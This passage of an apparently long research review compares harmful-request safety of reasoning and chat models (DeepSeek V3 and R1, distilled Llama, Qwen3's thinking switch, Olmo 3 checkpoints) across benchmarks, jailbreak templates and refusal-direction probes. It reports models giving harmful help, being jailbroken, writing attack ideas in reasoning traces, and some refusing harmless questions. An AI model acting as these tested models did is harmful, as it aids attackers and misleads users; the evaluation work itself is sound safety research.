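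Fewer refusals account for only a third of the difference. R1 rejected 28 fewer questions than V3 (63 versus 91) and gave 57 fewer safe answers that engaged with the question (775 versus 832). On balance, R1 more often gave an unsafe answer where V3 had given a careful one.

DeepSeek's claim that R1 does "exceptionally well" on illegal behavior and ethics is misleading because it fits only the filtered results. R1's rate on illegal acts is 6.6% with the filter and 28.9% without it. The unfiltered rate is the worst of the six models compared, behind even GPT-4o's 22.5%.

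DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages, using only a sample of them for the less common languages. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a near tie on this test, with V3 scoring 75.3% and R1 74.2% on a scale that gives five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. The same scale would give V3 80.8% and R1 73.7% on the original Chinese and English responses, so the scale doesn't explain the tie. R1 did about as well in 50 languages as in two, while V3 lost more than five points. V3's advantage therefore seems to lie mainly in Chinese and English, as it would if V3 had learned its caution from examples in those languages.

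### HarmBench and the visible trace

HarmBench is a public collection of harmful requests. DeepSeek used GPT-4o to judge the responses because it found the usual judge, a small Llama 2 model, unreliable. Without the filter, 67.0% of V3's responses were safe. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 58.0% for R1 with the reasoning trace hidden and 35.0% with it shown.

The gap between V3 and R1 is 32 points (67.0 vs. 35.0) if R1's reasoning trace counts, and 9 points (67.0 vs. 58.0) if it doesn't. The other 23 points come from counting the trace, a kind of text that V3 doesn't write.

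DeepSeek labels the middle result "hide cot" (for chain of thought) but does not explain how it hid the trace. Most likely R1 wrote its trace as usual and the judge received only the final answer, as in DeepSeek's tests of writing quality. If so, for about 23% of the requests R1 wrote something harmful in its trace and then gave an acceptable answer. A user who can read the trace sees that material, so 35.0% is a fair measure of R1's full output. But V3 produces only answers, so its 67.0% should be compared with R1's 58.0%.

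Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, also found R1's traces less safe than its answers, by about 3 to 14 points across four sets of prompts. In one example, the user wants to break into the United Nations' computer network. R1 discusses phishing emails and attacks through outside suppliers in its trace, then notes that this is illegal and answers with a one-line refusal.

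DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to requests involving intellectual property. For example, R1 doesn't refuse when a user asks for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". Most people would consider that much less serious than helping someone make a bomb, but HarmBench counts both as failures. DeepSeek doesn't say how many of R1's failures were of this kind, or how V3 handled the same requests. If V3 also wrote out the lyrics, copyright would explain why both scores are low but not why they differ.

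In DeepSeek's average over six public safety tests, V3 scores 91.5% and R1, with its trace shown, scores 85.9%. HarmBench also accounts for nearly all of this difference. On each of the other five tests, both models score above 93% and are within three points of each other.

### HarmBench without the song lyrics

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave both models 200 HarmBench requests from six categories, none of which concerns copyright. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as harmful or harmless, flagged 30.0% of R1's responses and 18.0% of V3's, so copyright can't fully explain the difference between the models. They don't make clear whether Llama Guard saw R1's reasoning traces, so part of the 12-point difference could have the same source as the 23 points in DeepSeek's test.

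Half of the gap between R1 and V3 comes from one category, chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Llama Guard flagged 13 of R1's 28 responses there (46.4%) and 1 of V3's (3.6%). On the other 172 requests, it flagged 47 of R1's responses and 35 of V3's. R1 also did worse on cybercrime, illegal activity, misinformation and general harm, but by much smaller margins, and the two models tied on harassment. A general loss of caution should affect the categories more evenly. It looks more like V3's safety training covered chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and R1's did not.

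Marjanović and colleagues call R1's weakness unsurprising because the model "has not undergone extensive safety training", and write only that the gap between R1 and V3 raises questions about the effects of reasoning training. Light safety training would explain why R1 is unsafe, but it would explain the gap only if V3 had more, and DeepSeek has not documented V3's safety training.

Researchers gave R1 the Defining Issues Test, which scores moral reasoning from 0 to 100, with higher scores for appeals to universal principles. R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, while GPT-4 had scored about 56 and 49 in earlier studies. V3 didn't take the test, so the scores don't show whether R1's training changed its moral reasoning.

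They also found that R1 often wrote no reasoning trace when asked questions about culture in Chinese. This matters for DeepSeek's test too, because half of its 1,120 questions are in Chinese. If R1 skipped the trace on many of those, its 25.2% is an average over answers with and without a trace.

### Models that learned to reason by imitation

V3 and R1 are two branches from the same base model, so the difference between them isn't a before-and-after measurement. The largest distilled model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, allows such a measurement because it was trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already refused many harmful requests. *DeepSeek-R1* lists base models as the starting points of the other five distilled models. Those base models had no trained refusals to lose, and comparing the distilled models with the chat versions of Qwen or Llama would again compare two branches.

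Zhou and colleagues tested R1 against V3, and the distilled 70B model against Llama 3.3, with GPT-4o as the judge. They report most results as safety rates, which the table shows as unsafe rates so that a higher number is always worse.

| Test (number of prompts) | Llama 3.3 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests against laws or company policies (5,694) | 47.1% | 54.0% | 61.2% | 48.4% |
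| Help with cyberattacks (377) | 72.9% | 77.7% | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter (500) | 29.6% | 56.8% | 17.8% | 50.4% |
| Phishing conversations (200) | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Injected instructions (251) | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% |
| Jailbreaks (810) | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% |

The distilled model did worse than Llama 3.3 on every test except jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. This exception contradicts the paper's conclusion that distillation reduced safety in all the tests, but the overall decline in safety is clear.

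DeepSeek trained the distilled model only by fine-tuning it on R1's SFT examples, so reinforcement learning (RL) on that model can't have caused these losses. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning weakened a chat model's safety even when the people doing it meant no harm. RL could at most have affected the distilled model indirectly, through the examples that an RL-trained checkpoint wrote.

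The code interpreter test is the most useful one for understanding R1. The model can run programs and is prompted to attack the system it runs on or to help deceive people. The distilled model's unsafe rate is 27 points above Llama 3.3's, and R1's is 33 points above V3's. Three of the five kinds of misuse account for most of the rise in both pairs. For actions that an intruder takes after breaking in, the rate rises from 24% in Llama 3.3 to 68% in the distilled model, and from 10% in V3 to 70% in R1. For social engineering (manipulating people), it rises from 41% to 77% in the first pair and from 6% to 59% in the second. Imitating R1's examples was enough to produce this pattern in Llama. R1 learned from the same examples, so RL isn't needed to explain its high rates.

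On the broadest test, which uses requests that violate laws or policies, the distilled model is 7 points less safe than Llama 3.3, but R1 is 13 points safer than V3. Unlike the distilled model, R1 went through a safety training stage. If that stage was short and covered common harms but few technical ones, it would produce about this result, with R1 ahead of V3 on general requests and behind it on cyberattacks.

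Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. V3 complied fully with 98% and R1 with 96%, while Llama 3.3 complied fully with 96.8% and the distilled model with 94.8%. So neither reasoning model had become more willing to comply in general. V3 and R1 also refused different kinds of questions. R1 refused 4 of 25 questions about discrimination against invented groups, and answered one about visas for purple carrots with a statement on the People's Republic of China's commitment to equality. V3 refused none of those, but it refused 5 of 25 questions about the private lives of fictional characters, of which R1 refused 2. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the two models may have had different safety training.

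R1 is more dangerous than V3 partly because it is more skilled. In the phishing test, both models attempted the deception in every conversation, so their unsafe rates were identical, but a grader scored R1's persuasion at 3.78 out of 5 and V3's at 2.58. When both models gave unsafe answers to a request that went against laws or policies, R1's answers were generally more useful to the person asking. This difference in skill isn't a change in values as measured by what the models refuse.

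### Jailbreaks and the 2025 updates

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the two models differed most when DeepSeek combined its test questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. V3's unsafe rate rose from 17.6% to 36.4%, and R1's from 25.2% to 85.9%. Reasoning training alone may not explain R1's rate, since OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, had an unsafe rate of 12.1% in the same test. However, o1 was helped by whatever filters OpenAI runs around it.

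Outside researchers who used other attacks didn't reproduce the 50-point gap. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 write the jailbreaks, which succeeded 66.0% of the time against V3 and 72.5% against R1. They succeeded 73.0% of the time against Gemma 2, a small Google model that had complied with almost none of the plain requests. In Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak test, R1 was safer than V3 by more than 10 points. Perhaps R1 is especially prone to follow something in DeepSeek's templates. Because the gap shrinks to 6.5 points or reverses with other attacks, it is poor evidence of a general disposition.

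R1's traces give some idea of why the results vary so much. In some of the jailbreaks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the trace identified the danger and R1 refused. In others, the trace identified the danger but R1 complied anyway, or the disguise worked and the trace described the request as harmless. Reasoning before answering gives R1 another chance to detect a trick, but it can also produce a rationale for complying.

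The gap on plain requests closed after DeepSeek updated both models. For its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested V3-0324, the March 2025 update, and R1-0528, the May update. On 120 harmful prompts, the unsafe rates were 30.8% for V3-0324 and 30.0% for R1-0528. Under jailbreaks, they were 66.7% and 39.6%. Marjanović and colleagues had used the same categories and measured 18.0% for the original V3 and 30.0% for the original R1. The prompts and judges differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the gap closed because V3 became less safe. On chemical and biological weapons and drugs, V3-0324 gave harmful help in 45% of cases. Both versions of V3 come from the same base, so the original's low rate in that category was probably due to refusals rather than ignorance of chemistry.

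The same *FlagEval Findings Report* covers V3.1, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. V3.1's unsafe rate on plain requests was 28.3% without a trace and 26.7% with one, a difference of two prompts in 120. If the original R1 behaved similarly, writing a trace would explain little of the gap in final answers, and most of the gap would come from the models' different weights.

### Did reasoning RL erode R1's refusals?

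R1 never had V3's refusals, so these results can't show that reasoning RL eroded them. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base after the first round of reinforcement learning, so only the second round could have directly eroded R1's refusals, which it had just learned from its SFT examples. That round had 1,300 steps without a safety reward, followed by 400 with one, which should have strengthened refusals.

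The other explanation is that R1 received less safety training than V3, or a different kind. The second possibility is better supported, while the first is a guess. The two models refuse different harmless questions, and R1 does much worse than V3 on weapons and code misuse but better on the broadest set of harmful requests. V3's lead also nearly disappears outside Chinese and English. Training the models on separate sets of safety examples could easily produce this uneven pattern, whereas uniform pressure against refusing would not obviously do so. Results from the distilled Llama model also show that imitation alone can cause losses similar to R1's.

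The second reading fits the evidence better, but RL could still have made the model somewhat less safe during the 1,300 steps, and the safety stage could then have masked the change. To find out, DeepSeek would have to run the same harmful requests on two unreleased sets of weights: the checkpoint it calls Dev3, from just before the second round, and the model at step 1,300. Any rise in the unsafe rate between them would come from RL without a safety reward. The change from step 1,300 to the finished R1 would show how much the last 400 steps repaired.

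## Switching thinking on and off in one model, from Qwen3 in April 2025

V3 and R1 differ in both their weights and how they answer, but Qwen3 lets researchers change only how a model answers. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, released this family of eight open-weight models in April 2025, and each can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Both modes use the same weights, which have been through all of the training, including reasoning RL, so a Qwen3 model with thinking off can't stand in for a chat model that never had reasoning training.

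### How Qwen trained both modes

Only the two flagships, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through all four stages of post-training described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The first is a cold start, as in R1. Qwen collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science with known answers or test cases. It used an older chat model to remove problems whose answers were hard to check and problems the chat model could solve without step-by-step reasoning. QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, then wrote solutions to the rest. Qwen threw out solutions that were wrong, repetitive or obviously guessed, and fine-tuned the base model on a small selection of what remained. It kept this stage short to teach the pattern of reasoning and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning.

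The second stage is reasoning RL, which uses the same GRPO algorithm as DeepSeek and only 3,995 problems. In 170 steps, the 235B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, but the steps aren't equivalent because Qwen used large batches.

Until this point, the model always thought before answering. In the third stage, which Qwen calls thinking mode fusion, Qwen fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning traces. To make the examples with traces, Qwen had the model from the second stage solve the cold-start problems again and kept the good solutions. The examples without traces covered a much wider range of tasks, including code, mathematics, creative writing, role-play, translation and question answering.

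The last stage is general RL, with rewards for more than 20 kinds of task. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from a chat model that compared the response with a reference answer, and some from a reward model trained on human preferences. The Qwen3 report lists five target abilities: following instructions, keeping to a format, giving helpful and engaging answers to open-ended questions, using tools, and handling specialized tasks. The list doesn't include harmlessness, and the report doesn't describe a safety stage, though the human preference data may still have favored refusals of harmful requests.

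Qwen instead trained the six smaller models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B) by distillation from the flagships. The small models first trained on text that the flagships had generated in both modes. Each small model then generated its own responses, with or without thinking, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward those of a flagship. When Qwen compared distillation with reinforcement learning from the same 8B checkpoint, distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 and reinforcement learning reached 67.6%. Researchers have often tested the small models, which take the least compute to run, but these models never went through reasoning RL themselves.

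The fusion stage also trained the model to answer directly after an empty pair of reasoning tags, which turns thinking off. In the examples without a trace, Qwen left the tags empty, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* explains. A user can also ask for a direct answer with a short flag in the message, but then the model has to write the empty pair itself. Qwen tested this on the 32B model by inserting flags at random in long conversations. The model used the right mode 88.7% of the time after fusion and 98.9% after general RL. Inserting the empty pair is therefore safer for an experiment, because it doesn't depend on the model following the flag.

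### What the switch measures

Turning thinking on and off in a Qwen3 model measures only the mode effect. To measure the weight effect, researchers would also need a chat model trained from the same base without the reasoning stages, and Qwen didn't release one with the April models.

The switch therefore can't show what reinforcement learning did to the weights. If reasoning RL had raised a model's unsafe rate from 10% to 20% in both modes, a researcher comparing the two modes would find no difference and might conclude that the training hadn't changed the model's values.

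A difference between the modes could also come from the fusion stage rather than reinforcement learning. In that stage, the examples with traces were solutions to problems with checkable answers, while the everyday requests came without traces. If Qwen included any refusals, they were probably among the examples without traces. Qwen3 might then refuse less often with thinking on because its training included fewer refusals in that mode. So even the difference between modes is partly taught, and it doesn't isolate the effect of deliberating before answering.

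The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), on another switchable model, says that the separation between modes is highly sensitive to the proportions of training data and the training schedule. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on its successor, says that long thinking examples could dominate training, so that the model wrote a trace even when told not to. The developers solved this by giving every training prompt two responses, one with thinking and one without. A model trained this way would be a better subject than Qwen3 for studying the mode effect, since both modes would have learned from the same prompts.

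In Qwen's own tests, turning thinking on improves the finished 32B model's mathematics far more than its answers to everyday questions. The model solves 81.4% of AIME 2024 problems with thinking on and 31.0% with it off. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to everyday questions, it scores 93.8 with thinking on and 92.8 with it off. Qwen published these scores for each training stage from reasoning RL onward, but none of them measures safety.

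### Harmful requests with thinking on and off

Latif and colleagues tested the four smallest Qwen3 models on 1,636 harmful requests from two public collections, 1,200 from AILuminate and 436 from SORRY-Bench. Each model answered every request once with thinking on and once with it off. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, labeled the trace and the final answer separately as harmful (1) or not (0).

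This gives two unsafe rates for a model with thinking on. The first counts a response as unsafe only if the answer is harmful:

h_answer = h(answer)

The second also counts harm in the trace:

h_any = max( h(trace), h(answer) )

As with R1 on HarmBench, only the first is comparable with the rate for direct answers. Missing answers hardly matter here, because at least 98% of responses had a final answer. The last column of the table is the rate with thinking off plus the reported increase.

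| Model | Answer unsafe, thinking off | Answer unsafe, thinking on | Trace unsafe | Trace or answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 43.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 33.4% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 17.2% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 23.5% |

Answers were less safe with thinking on at every model size. The difference is statistically significant for the three smaller models but not quite for the 8B model (p = 0.054). The increase in harm anywhere in the response is significant for all four.

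The traces were harmful less often than the answers. Only the trace was harmful in about 4% to 5% of responses, and only the answer was harmful in 6% to 14%. On DeepSeek's HarmBench test, about 23% of R1's responses appeared to contain harm only in the trace. The small Qwen3 models rarely wrote something dangerous in the trace and then declined to repeat it in the answer. More often they thought about the request in general terms and put the harmful detail in the answer. The judge could have missed some harm in the traces because it was given only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of any long text.

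The effect had the same direction with two other judges, but its size differed. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which labels whether a response fulfills the request, put the 8B model's compliance at 37.1% with thinking off and 58.6% with thinking on. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 3.6% of the same model's responses to the AILuminate requests with thinking off and 9.1% with thinking on. Some of the large rise on SORRY-Bench may come from the trace. When Latif and colleagues reworded requests to make them more persuasive, they gave SORRY-Bench's judge the raw response, including the trace, and they may have done the same with the original requests.

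Neither mode offers much protection against a well-chosen rewording. Under the most effective of 20 styles, the four models complied with 93% to 95% of requests with thinking off and 98% to 99% with it on, so the mode made only a small difference.

Latif and colleagues' Qwen3 results can't support their claim of a broad loss of safety from reasoning post-training. As they note in their appendix, the switch doesn't measure the effect of a training stage. All four of these models are distilled, so none was itself trained with reasoning RL. The results do show that a user who turns on thinking in a small Qwen3 model should expect somewhat more harmful answers. Thinking is the default, so most users will have it on.

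### A conflict over the mid-sized models

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also used Qwen3's switch, but across the whole range of sizes, and found that the effect of thinking varied with model size. Thinking made the 0.6B model riskier, as in Latif and colleagues' test. In mid-sized models, it lowered risk, made instructions less usable and increased refusals. In the 235B model, it raised risk again.

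A third study, *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found that four models from the middle of the size range all gave more harmful responses with thinking on. It counted a response as harmful if GPT-4.1 scored it 3 or more out of 5. The share of harmful responses rose from 15.4% to 22.9% in the 4B model, from 9.8% to 15.7% in the 8B, from 7.4% to 14.1% in the 30B-A3B and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32B.

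| | Latif and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 models | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B | From 0.6B to 235B-A22B | 4B, 8B, 30B-A3B, 32B |
| Harmful requests | 1,636 from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench | 1,128, balanced across six topics and three levels of risk | HEx-PHI, a public collection |
| Main judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| What they measured | Share of harmful answers | Average risk (0 to 3), average usability (0 to 3), share of answers without a refusal phrase | Share of responses scoring at least 3 out of 5 |
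| Effect of thinking | Less safe at all four sizes | Less safe in the smallest and largest, safer in between | Less safe at all four sizes |

The scoring method could explain the conflict, because the average risk can fall while the share of harmful answers rises. Suppose that with thinking off, two answers in ten have the maximum risk of 3 and the rest have 0. The average risk is 0.6 and 20% of answers are harmful. If thinking produces four answers with a risk of 1 and six with 0, the average falls to 0.4 but the share with any harm doubles to 40%. Model size can't explain the conflict, because Yan and colleagues' four models are all between Gao and colleagues' smallest and largest in size.

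Refusals raise a similar problem, because Gao and colleagues detected them by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Their test doesn't count an answer as a refusal if it steers the user toward something harmless without using such a phrase, but Latif and colleagues' judge would normally rate it as safe. If thinking makes Qwen3 refuse more explicitly, the measured refusal rate would go up even if the number of harmful answers stayed the same.

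The sampling settings may also have differed. In its own tests, Qwen used a temperature (the amount of randomness) of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without. It penalized repetition in every test without thinking, but only in the writing tests with thinking. Gao and colleagues ran the open models with the recommended settings. If they used separate settings for each mode, they changed the sampling as well as whether the model thought first. Latif and colleagues avoided this by taking the most probable next token in both modes, although they ran the 4B and 8B models compressed to four bits, which may make them behave a little differently from the originals.

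The two studies that counted harmful answers deserve more weight on the narrower question of whether thinking leads to more of them, and both found that it does. But the increase for the 8B model is 1.7 points in one study and 6.0 in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Gao and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the additional harmful answers are also more severe.

With thinking on, the 235B model's answers scored 20.7 out of 100 for risk in Gao and colleagues' tests, against 4.3 for the 32B model and 3.2 for the 30B-A3B. They attribute the higher score to an "always-help" tendency that grows with scale, in which the model treats a malicious request as a reasonable hypothetical. The 32B model, the other flagship, went through the same four training stages and scored much lower, so those stages alone don't produce this weakness. But with only one model of the larger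 size, it is hard to tell whether the cause is scale or something particular to that model.

### Why an empty trace might help a model refuse

To look for an explanation, Yan and colleagues also recorded Qwen3-4B's internal activations on requests it refused and requests it fulfilled. They used the average difference between the two as a direction for refusal. Projecting new activations onto that direction gives a score for how close the model is to refusing. They made a second direction in the same way for harmful versus harmless requests.

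The 4B model's signals for harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart in both modes. Its signals for refusing and complying separated clearly with thinking off, especially at the empty space between the thinking tags, but overlapped throughout the trace with thinking on.

Some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next one, seem to be involved in refusal. As the model begins its answer, these heads focus on the empty thinking trace when thinking is off and on the word that marks the start of the assistant's turn when it is on. Disabling them weakened the refusal signal more than disabling randomly chosen heads did. The researchers propose that the empty trace makes the model less likely to rationalize complying.

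The same evidence could also mean that the heads reflect Qwen's choice of data. The empty pair of tags appeared in every direct example during fusion, so if refusals were mainly in those examples, the model could have learned to associate the empty pair with refusing. Testing the same heads in a model trained on paired responses, like A.X K2, would help decide between the two explanations. The intervention covers only one small model and measures an internal signal, which is weaker evidence than a change in the answers.

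The content of the trace also matters. Yan and colleagues identified three habits that often preceded harmful answers: looking for easy confirmation, relying on familiar shortcuts, and following only part of the instructions. Starting the trace with a sentence that commits the model to one of these habits increased the share of harmful responses by about 10 percentage points on average across eight models from several developers.

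They then fine-tuned the eight models on mathematics. Training on worked solutions to grade-school word problems increased the share of harmful responses by about 5 points on average. Training the models to copy text from the same problems barely changed it, so exposure to mathematical language wasn't the cause. The style of the solutions mattered more than the subject. In Qwen3-4B, long solutions rewritten to include the three habits raised the share by 22.2 points, while solutions of similar length without them lowered it by 5.7. In seven of the eight models, the versions with the habits led to more harmful responses than the versions without them.

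Unlike switching thinking on or off, this experiment changes the model's weights. It shows that imitating certain kinds of reasoning can make a model less safe even if every solution is correct and harmless. One possible reason is that refusal and mathematics share some neurons. When the researchers turned off the neurons most closely tied to refusal, harmful responses rose by 13.3 points and mathematical accuracy fell by 18.2 points, compared with a fall of 7.3 points in accuracy when they turned off random neurons. All the training was supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding correct answers has the same effect.

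The 30B-A3B model fits poorly with their claim that reasoning ability and harmfulness rise together. Thinking nearly doubled its share of harmful responses but raised its mathematics score only from 41.7% to 42.1%. Qwen reports that the same model scores 32.8% on AIME 2024 without thinking and 80.4% with it, so something in their test setup may have held back its reasoning.

### Moral verdicts

Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests. Madur tested the verdicts models give on moral dilemmas, which are less likely to have had their own training stage. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, the latter from a later Qwen generation. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also chose the ethical framework behind each judgment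 from six options.

| Model | Scenarios with a different verdict | Scenarios with a different framework |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Models don't always give the same verdict twice, even when the thinking setting stays the same. Depending on the model and mode, the three samples disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. If seven scenarios are unstable, and the model gives one verdict two-thirds of the time on each, two majority votes taken in the same mode would differ on about three of the seven by chance. The single flips in Claude and Gemini are well within what chance would produce. The 8 and 9 flips in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 are probably more than noise, but not by a wide margin.

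The larger changes in frameworks suggest that thinking alters the justification more readily than the conclusion. But the frameworks were also less stable, varying between samples on 4 to 22 scenarios. By the same rough calculation, 22 unstable scenarios would produce eight or nine changes even if the thinking setting stayed the same, so much of the shift in Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 could be noise. DeepSeek-V3.1's 19% is harder to explain as noise, and its changes leaned slightly toward utilitarianism, which rose from 43% to 48% of its answers.

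Madur also reports that thinking brought the models closer together on difficult cases. On the 21 scenarios where at least one model had dissented with thinking off, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Some of that increase would be expected anyway, because part of the original disagreement was chance, and scenarios picked for their disagreement in one round tend to show less of it in the next. But thinking also produced a dissenter in four of the 79 scenarios on which all five models had agreed.

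Thinking may have made some verdicts more consistent. Ten of the dilemmas came in three versions that differed only in a detail such as a person's nationality or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict between versions in three of the ten dilemmas without thinking and in one with thinking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 went from two to one, and the other models stayed at one. The differences are only one or two dilemmas per model, so they are suggestive at best.

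DeepSeek-V3.1 gives the same verdict with thinking on and off in 92 of the 100 scenarios. Madur didn't test the original V3, however, so the verdicts in both modes could be very different from that model's.

### Qwen separates its modes and DeepSeek combines them

In July 2025 Qwen began to replace the switch with separate models, an Instruct model that answers directly and a Thinking model that always reasons first. Their names end in 2507, for the year and month. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, for instance, that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 cannot switch modes. Combining the modes had made the 32B model slightly worse at math and programming. During the two stages after reasoning RL, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 83.8% to 81.4%, and its score on a programming test fell from 68.4% to 65.7%. Qwen suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model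 on the hardest problems, but accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

After the split, comparing values with thinking on and off meant comparing two sets of weights, as with V3 and R1, so the effect of the mode could no longer be separated from the effect of the weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* predates these models, so we can't tell from its four stages how they differ. It also matters which version a study used, because a name such as Qwen3-30B, which appears in research on gambles and safety, can refer to the April model or to either of its successors.

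Researchers can try to make the missing measurement by inserting an empty trace into a Thinking model's reply, as they have done with the Olmo 3 Think models. The April Qwen3 models had learned to answer after an empty trace, but a model that has only ever answered after thinking may respond strangely. A change in its refusals could then come from the unfamiliar format rather than from its values.

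DeepSeek did the opposite in August 2025 with V3.1, which can answer in either mode. Unlike R1, V3.1 can be used to measure how reasoning-trained weights behave when they answer directly. Adding the chat model V3-0324 to the comparison lets us split the total difference into a weight effect and a mode effect. In FlagEval's test of 120 plain harmful requests, the weight effect lowers the unsafe rate by 2.5 percentage points (three requests) and the mode effect lowers it by 1.7 (two requests).

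Both are too small to distinguish from chance. V3.1 also replaced both earlier lines, so DeepSeek no longer had a current chat model without the reasoning training.

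## Olmo 3 and the release of every training stage, from late 2025

DeepSeek never released the intermediate checkpoints of R1, and the April 2025 Qwen3 models came without a separate chat model to compare them with. The Allen Institute for AI filled both gaps in late 2025 with Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. It includes a reasoning model, Think, and a chat model, Instruct, which share a base. The institute released the weights of both after every stage of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the training in *Olmo 3* and list the other public materials: the pretraining text, SFT examples, preference pairs, RL prompts, code and training logs. If Think and Instruct respond differently to a harmful request, a researcher can look for the stage where the difference appeared and read the examples used in it.

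The Olmo 3 7B base model trained on about six trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents. The middle step, called mid-training, deliberately included some instructions with responses and some reasoning traces, so the base model had already trained on examples of assistant behavior before post-training began.

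### The family tree

```
Base
├── Think-SFT
│   ├── Think-DPO ───── Think (after RL)
│   └── Instruct-SFT ── Instruct-DPO ── Instruct (after RL)
└── RL-Zero (RL only): Math, Code, Instruction following, General, Mix
```

The Think and Instruct branches separate at Think-SFT, after the base model has been taught to reason by SFT. The developers made Instruct-SFT by training a copy of Think-SFT on direct answers. They started from Think-SFT because, in a trial, doing so raised the chat model's average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Since Instruct was also first trained to reason, comparing it with Think can't show what learning to reason did to the base. Both branches also end in RL, so neither can serve as a control without it.

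Think-SFT is a distilled model. QwQ-32B, the older Qwen model that also generated Qwen3's first reasoning examples, produced most of the mathematics and code solutions in Think-SFT's training data. DeepSeek-R1 produced the reasoning traces and answers for everyday chat and for prompts from three safety datasets, so Think learned to refuse largely by imitating R1. Ettinger and colleagues describe filters that removed incomplete, repetitive and incorrect responses, but they mention no check that R1's answers to harmful requests were harmless. They did remove examples whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, presumably because they thought a student model could pick up its teacher's opinions.

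For Instruct-SFT, the developers removed the traces from examples that had them and replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from GPT-4.1. The table compares the two 7B recipes.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Base | Think-SFT |
| SFT examples | 2.27 million | 2.15 million |
| Share of SFT prompts from safety datasets | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Preference pairs for DPO | 200,000 | 260,000 |
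| Share of DPO prompts from safety datasets | 5.9% | 10.3% |
| RL prompts | 105,000 | 172,000 |
| Mathematics and code in RL | 51% | 49% |
| Instruction following in RL | 29% | 22% |
| General chat in RL | 20% | 29% |

Unusually, for each prompt in Think's preference set, the preferred response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and nobody checks which is better. The model is meant to learn from the difference in quality, even if the preferred response is no better than what it can already write. Instruct's set is built the same way with thinking off, and adds multi-turn conversations and pairs ranked by a GPT model.

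In the RL stage, a program checks answers in mathematics and code, and whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. For general chat, Qwen3-32B scores each response from 0 to 1, sometimes against a reference answer. None of the rewards is specific to safety. Some of the chat prompts may still be harmful requests, because they come partly from real conversations and partly from the training data of an older model, Tülu 3, which also supplied the safety prompts for SFT. The developers dropped the penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the objective doesn't keep the model near its starting point.

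### Unsafe rates by stage

Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7B checkpoints with the same requests and judge they used for Qwen3. These are the unsafe rates for final answers in the two main branches.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think-SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think-DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct-SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
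| Instruct-DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

The first SFT stage makes by far the largest change, lowering the rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 8.9%. The second round of SFT, which turns Think-SFT into Instruct-SFT, lowers it to 3.0%. No later stage changes the rate in either branch by as much as 5 points.

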